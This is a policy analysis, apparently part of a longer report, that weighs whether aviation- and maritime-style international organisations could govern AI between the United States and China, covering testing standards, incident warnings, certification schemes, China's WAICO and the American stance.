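The comparison with radio fails for a different reason. An agent that uses an unknown format gets no answer, but it doesn't interfere with anyone else's messages as a stray transmitter would. It could still flood a website with junk requests, but the website can block it, so the website's owner is more like a port or an airport than a radio listener.

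Aviation is the better comparison, and it supports the view that rivals will face little pressure to join, since Aeroflot flew to New York while the Soviet Union was still outside ICAO. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, and the assistants on Chinese phones mostly serve Chinese users, so agent traffic between the United States and China is probably small. That could change if agents take over a large part of the two countries' ordinary trade in goods, which is still worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or if governments make identity codes a condition of entry, as China plans to. A foreign company could meet that condition as Aeroflot met foreign rules, by adding the Chinese code only to the agents it runs in China.

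China and the United States seem more likely to compete over third countries than to agree on a common regime. A retailer in Brazil or Indonesia will want its agents to reach both Chinese suppliers and American payment companies. If most of those agents use A2A, Chinese exporters will use it abroad whatever the rules are at home. If China sells AIP along with its phones and cloud services, some countries may adopt it, as Eastern Europe adopted SECAM.

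### Shared ways of testing models

The United States and China both take part in the main international committees that work on AI testing. ISO and IEC jointly run one of these, SC 42, in which each participating country has one vote. The American standards institute ANSI provides its secretariat. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, and its first chair was then a senior director at Huawei. Companies' experts sit in the national delegations, so Chinese and American engineers comment on the same drafts.

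The ITU also works on testing. Recommendation F.748.44, which members approved on 16 March 2025, explains how to benchmark foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. The benchmarks cover understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. According to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), the purpose is to make models comparable and help users choose products. Members approved a companion on general criteria, F.748.77, that December. It also covers security, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. The ITU names SC 42 as a body it consults on F.748.77. The space for supporting members in its entry for F.748.44 is blank, so the entry is not evidence that American and Chinese companies drafted that text together.

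Neither power would lose much by ignoring these documents. A laboratory in Hangzhou can run an American benchmark without permission, and developers in both countries already publish scores on many of the same public tests. If a foreign government required its own test before a model could go on sale, the developer would have to test twice, which would cost little compared with training the model. A common test could save that cost, much as a ship's certificate saves a second inspection, but only for models that companies sell in both countries.

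Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share, and none of the six headings in F.748.44 covers whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Good questions on that subject are themselves sensitive, and a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass. Governments can also learn a good deal without sharing. In 2025 the American government's AI testing centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had published them for anyone to download. Chinese testers cannot download the leading American models, so China would probably gain more from joint testing than the United States would. That gives Washington a reason to ask for something in return or to stay out.

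### Warnings about incidents

The spread of open-source protocols gives both countries a reason to warn each other about flaws. A flaw in A2A could affect both Huawei's phones and Microsoft's cloud customers. But the code's maintainers normally publish fixes for everyone, so a power that refused to join a warning scheme would miss only the early, confidential notices.

Governments are least willing to share those early notices, because a flaw that only one side knows about is useful to spies. In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, open-source code used in a huge number of programs, and told the American foundation that maintains the code. The Chinese industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. The engineer and the foundation had treated the flaw as a common problem,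 and the ministry's reaction suggests that it also wanted to know first.

Rival governments should find accidents easier to discuss. If an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a hospital's records, the developer's government gains no advantage over its rival by keeping quiet, though the developer may want to avoid the embarrassment. A contact point would be enough for sharing warnings about such accidents. The Soviet Union, Japan and the United States agreed among themselves to link their air traffic control centres after 1983, and two governments could set up a similar link for AI without agreeing on anything else.

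### Limits on training and release

A power that stayed outside a common limit on dangerous models would lose nothing and would benefit from the other side's restraint. Compatible software does not change this cooperation problem, because American and Chinese agents can exchange messages perfectly while both countries race to train more dangerous models.

There is no gateway for published models either, because once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them to any country. The danger crosses borders as radio waves do. But a station that shares a rival's frequency has its own signal disrupted, whereas a developer who publishes a dangerous model still has a working product. Each government does have its own reasons to stop some releases, since a disease created abroad with a model's help would not stay there. The two countries may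 therefore end up with similar limits on releasing such models without a common body, but those limits would not restrain a military programme that keeps its models secret.

Cutting a country off from the shared protocols would also be a poor penalty for breaking a limit. The United States could press the Agentic AI Foundation to expel its Chinese members, but Huawei would still have the code and could keep using it. An identity register would give more leverage, because a government could refuse to recognise agents from a country that broke the rules. But the Ohio company would also lose its order, and as long as few orders cross the border this way, the refusal would put little pressure on Beijing.

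## Proposals for an AI organisation on the aviation or maritime model

The most detailed proposal modelled on ICAO and the IMO relies on trade in ordinary goods and services to put pressure on countries. This is because China would lose little if Americans refused to deal with its AI agents, but a great deal if they refused to buy any product that Chinese AI had helped to make.

### Certifying countries

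*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a five-step scheme in which an International AI Organization would certify countries whose governments oversee AI developers properly. Its twelve authors were mostly academics and policy researchers, and two worked for Microsoft.

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing advanced AI, with advice from companies and researchers.
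2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator inspects the companies there.
3. The organisation examines the country's laws and its ability to enforce them. If both are good enough, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified country.
5. They may also refuse to sell uncertified countries the specialised chips that developers need to train advanced models.

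The paper outlines what the standards might require. A company would need a licence to train a model using more than, for example, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to describe its data, hardware and training method to the regulator beforehand. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need licences, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies, but would have to punish offenders itself.

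The main reason for certifying countries rather than companies is to protect secrets, since international inspectors might learn a company's training methods and pass them to a rival. Under this scheme, American officials would inspect American companies, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, and the organisation would judge only how well the officials did their work.

The scheme combines features of ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments that writes rules against money laundering. The FATF publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries that apply its rules badly, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries more cautiously.

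| Feature of the scheme | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Auditing governments | ICAO, the IMO and the FATF |
| Other countries penalise a bad result | American limits on airlines from countries with weak safety oversight; detention of ships in port |
| Testing whether laws work in practice | The FATF, which assesses eleven outcomes |
| Requiring members to enforce the rules against outsiders | Some IMO rules |
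| Help for governments that lack expertise | ICAO and the IMO |
| Withholding chips | Export-control groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group |

Trade bans often fail because each country would rather leave the cost to the others and make exceptions for the cheap foreign products it wants. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that write the import ban into their own law. A member that made exceptions would then risk losing its own certificate, and with it its sales to the other members. They concede that this stricter version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left.

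The offer of chips is a limited incentive for China. According to the paper, certification would probably be necessary for buying them but not sufficient. Washington already limits which chips China can buy, mainly for military reasons, so China could meet every standard and still not get the best ones.

Trager and colleagues write that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have broadly the same interests in aviation but somewhat divergent ones in AI, and they leave open whether the organisation should belong to the UN. Their comparison makes cooperation on aviation sound easier than it was, since the Soviet Union, one of the five, stayed out of ICAO until 1970. To keep the leading powers in, the paper suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for those most advanced in nuclear technology.

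### Copying functions

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) includes a chapter on ICAO by David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, alongside chapters on the IAEA, the particle physics laboratory CERN, the UN's climate science panel and several financial bodies. Microsoft concluded from the collection that copying one institution was the wrong approach. It preferred to ask which functions AI needs, and from ICAO it took the function of setting global standards. It also thought that binding treaties were easier to get when ICAO was founded, at the end of the Second World War, than they are now.

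One of the company's goals is "regulatory interoperability", meaning that different countries' rules should fit together. This would save companies the cost of repeated tests. But American and Chinese developers sell few models in each other's countries, so the saving gives their governments little reason to join a common body.

Jianyun Huang's article on Völkerrechtsblog proposes a treaty organisation with more power than ICAO. Members would first sign a general convention and then add protocols as they agreed on more. Huang intends this to avoid the long negotiations that preceded the IAEA. The organisation would set binding safety tests for high-risk uses of AI and monitor compliance. It would also run a shared pool of computing power and a fund for transferring technology to poorer countries. Huang calls it the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is also the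 name of a body China founded eight days before the article appeared.

### China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xi Jinping announced it at a conference there the next day as a response to developing countries' call, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, 38 countries had signed, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

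China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first signatory to approve it and that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational a few days later.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of WAICO's members. The 37 have about two-fifths of the world's people and include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. None belongs to the European Union or to the G7 group of rich democracies, and India and South Korea are not on the list either.

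WAICO has little in common with ICAO beyond having a council and a secretariat. According to SESEC, it has three priorities: helping poorer countries build AI skills, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and supporting the UN's work. These do not include Huang's binding tests. The agreement mentions reducing risks, but SESEC describes no standards that members must meet, no audits and no penalties. WAICO also operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

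The closest Cold War parallel is probably Intersputnik, the Soviet satellite organisation, where one member also supplied the technology and the others joined largely because it was cheap. WAICO's members may still adopt Chinese technical standards, as SESEC suggests, but they would be choosing a supplier rather than agreeing to restrictions.

### The American position

The Trump administration has rejected the idea of a global framework for governing AI. At a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, said governments should see AI as an opportunity rather than mainly as something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The summit was part of Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative that about two dozen countries have joined to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models.

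In August the State Department drafted a letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft, seen by Reuters, warned that governments joining China's organisation would be left out of the American coalition, according to ChinaTechNews' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. China's foreign ministry answered that each country had the right to choose its partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026).

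Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing directly. *Шанхайская симфония* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported in July that the two governments planned high-level talks for September on the risks of the most advanced models, the first such consultations between their agencies under Donald Trump. Such talks do not require an organisation or commit either side to one.

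### The United Nations' panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has forty experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's effects and risks each year. Governments, companies and others exchange views at the dialogue. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

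Neither body can set standards, and both deal only with non-military AI. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members when the Assembly voted on them in February 2026. China and most American allies were among the 117 countries in favour. American opposition did not stop the panel from starting work, because a scientific report needs no country's consent. A scheme that depended on closing markets would be much harder to start without the largest market.

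### The argument for the aviation model

Few advocates set out the whole case for the aviation or maritime model in order, but it needs three premises.

1. Cold War rivals joined the ITU, ICAO and IMCO because they needed compatible systems.
2. A regime for AI can create a similar need.
3. States that join because of that need will accept limits on dangerous AI.

Each premise could be true without the others, so the Cold War record has to support all three.

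### Did rivals join because they needed compatible systems?

Radio comes closest, but the pressure on the Soviet Union came from interference, not incompatible equipment, and China went 22 years without an ITU seat. Shipping and aviation fit less well, because foreign officials decided whether a Soviet ship or aircraft could enter their ports or airspace, whatever its equipment.

A more accurate premise is that rivals joined when foreign governments controlled access to something they wanted, and membership made that access easier or gave them a say over its terms. China also required UN recognition before it would join.

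Critics of the aviation model can also point out that the Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 26 years after the Chicago conference. If an AI organisation opened in 2027 and one of the two leading powers waited as long, that power would join in 2053.

Defenders can reply that the Soviet delay in joining ICAO did little harm, since Soviet engineers had arrived at many of its practices on their own. But a government that does not want to license its AI developers has no engineering reason to start. Defenders might also argue that trade in AI will grow much faster than Aeroflot's network did, so staying out would become expensive sooner. That might happen, but the outsider's models would also be improving in the meantime.

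### Can trade rules create the need?

American and Chinese AI systems have little need to work together, so the incentive to join an AI organisation would have to come from import bans like those Trager and colleagues propose. One objection is that governments would be choosing to impose these bans, whereas interference on a crowded frequency harms a radio station whatever any government decides.

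This objection is weaker than it seems. Governments also impose the exclusion in shipping, and the rule has worked reasonably well. A state that loses its export markets loses the same money whether engineering or law has closed them. The effect of a ban depends on how much of the state's trade it covers and whether it lasts.

Suppose a country earns 200 a year from exports that involve its AI, and meeting the standards would cost it 80. If certified countries buy 60% of those exports, staying out costs it 120 in banned sales, so it joins. If they buy only 30%, staying out costs 60, so it does not. The break-even share is 40%, or higher if the country can sell the banned goods elsewhere. China has a huge home market, and its 37 fellow WAICO signatories might go on buying its exports, so a ban by the United States and its closest allies might not cover enough of its trade.

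The FATF offers the best evidence that such pressure can change a large power's behaviour. In June 2000 it publicly listed Russia among fifteen countries and territories it considered uncooperative. Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in October 2002 and joined the FATF in June 2003. But Russia was then trying to attract Western investment and was on fairly good terms with the governments that ran the FATF. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and Russia's conduct of the war did not change.

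A ban on AI would also be harder to apply than a rule about ships. A port inspector can count lifeboats, but a customs officer cannot tell by examining a washing machine whether a Chinese model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues point to techniques for marking digital files and to the timber trade, where auditors trace certified wood from forest to shop. These methods could help with a model that a company sells as a product, but would help much less with one that a designer used once, two steps back in the supply chain.

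Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models, and companies in America and Europe build products on these models. A strict ban would therefore harm members' own companies. A narrower ban that covered only foreign AI services would be easier to enforce, but China would lose much less from it.

The most serious difficulty is that a rival may not believe compliance would earn it a certificate, and without that belief the scheme gives it no reason to comply. When European ports began to inspect all foreign ships, they applied the same rule to Liberian, Greek and Soviet ones. An American-led ban, by contrast, would come from a government that already restricts China's access to chips and has drafted a letter telling other countries to choose between the two coalitions. Beijing would have good reason to expect that no amount of compliance would earn it a certificate.

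### Will members accept limits on dangerous AI?

The Cold War organisations mostly kept rivals in by requiring little of them, and the Soviet Union never joined the IMF, which required more. The FATF is the best counterexample, because its members accept intrusive rules on banking and publish reviews of one another. However, those rules target criminals, and governments give up little military power by following them.

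Trager and colleagues, like Huang, leave military AI out of their scheme. They define civilian AI as everything except systems built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. This exclusion is much like the Chicago Convention's exemption for military aircraft. It leaves out much of the AI that worries people most, such as secret systems for cyberattacks or weapons design.

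They give two reasons for starting with civilian AI. Private companies do most of the advanced work, so a civilian regime would cover the frontier models. It could also give governments practice with methods that they might later apply to armed forces. The first reason is strong, and their definition supports it. A company that trains a model as a commercial product would have to follow the rules even if an army later used the model, whereas the Chicago Convention stops covering an aircraft once it carries troops.

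But a government could escape the rules by moving a project into a defence laboratory, and strict civilian rules would make that more attractive. Aviation offers little support for the hope that civilian rules will spread to armed forces. Military aircraft are still exempt eighty years after the Chicago Convention, and the main change for them, the duty not to shoot at airliners, came only after the attack on flight 007.

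Secrecy is another obstacle. To set a sensible computing threshold, the organisation would need to know how much developers can now achieve with a given amount of computing power, which is partly a commercial and military secret. Trager and colleagues suggest following the IAEA, which began using intelligence from governments after inspectors found hidden nuclear sites in Iraq following the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's staff signed confidentiality agreements, and governments could brief the director general privately. A government might also recommend a limit without explaining why.

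That last option would probably fail between rivals. If Washington told Beijing to stop some kind of training for reasons it could not reveal, Beijing would reasonably suspect that the rule was meant to slow China down. The paper accepts that states at the frontier would sometimes refuse to share information even when sharing it would serve the public.

Letting each country inspect its own companies also leaves a problem of trust. Beijing would have to believe that American regulators were strict with American companies, and Washington would have to believe the same of Chinese ones. ICAO took about fifty years to begin checking governments' own reports on aviation safety. Governments usually want their airlines to be safe, whereas a government that hopes to win a race in AI has a reason to go easy on its leading developers.

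### One organisation or several?

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that no single body will govern AI. The technology raises too many different problems, and governments disagree too much about them. They expect a set of overlapping institutions, which political scientists call a regime complex. Microsoft's volume reaches much the same conclusion.

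Cold War experience gives this argument some support. The Soviet Union could refuse ICAO and still take part in the ITU and IMCO because the three were separate. If one organisation had covered radio, ships and aircraft, Moscow would have had to accept all of it or none, and its wish to control its airspace might have kept it out of the radio agreements as well. Separate bodies for AI incidents, testing and trade would let the United States and China join the ones they could accept.

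The drawback of having several bodies is that each government can avoid whichever one has the strictest requirements. A body that limited the training of dangerous models would probably attract the fewest rivals. Supporters of a single organisation therefore want to tie limits to benefits, so that a government could not get chips or market access without accepting the rules. This is reasonable, but it works only if the benefits outweigh the limits for both powers, and neither now depends on the other for AI services.

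Overlapping bodies also depend on governments letting other countries belong to more than one. Cuba and Algeria, for example, could use both Intelsat and Intersputnik. The American draft letter, however, would make Kazakhstan give up one of its two memberships.

### What a weaker body could still offer

An organisation that cannot restrict what countries do still gives rivals somewhere to meet. An AI body with a small technical staff could also investigate an accident that harmed several countries, as ICAO did with flight 007. Rivals might not need to join, since WAICO's council can admit non-members as observers, and the Soviet Union followed ICAO's discussions as an observer for years.

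It also matters who is present when members write the rules, as the Soviet choice of Inmarsat over Intelsat suggests. Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that a small group of governments could start, admitting others later. That would be quicker and might put pressure on governments holding out for a better deal. But China would then face finished rules written by its rival, much as the United States would if it joined WAICO now. Reserved board seats would help only if both powers had them from the start.

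Finally, a standard can influence countries that have not joined the body that sets it, as ICAO's standards do in Taiwan. A Chinese developer that wanted to sell a model in Europe might likewise have to meet a standard that Beijing had never accepted. But the standard would apply only to the models sold abroad, and the developer could still train whatever it liked for customers at home.
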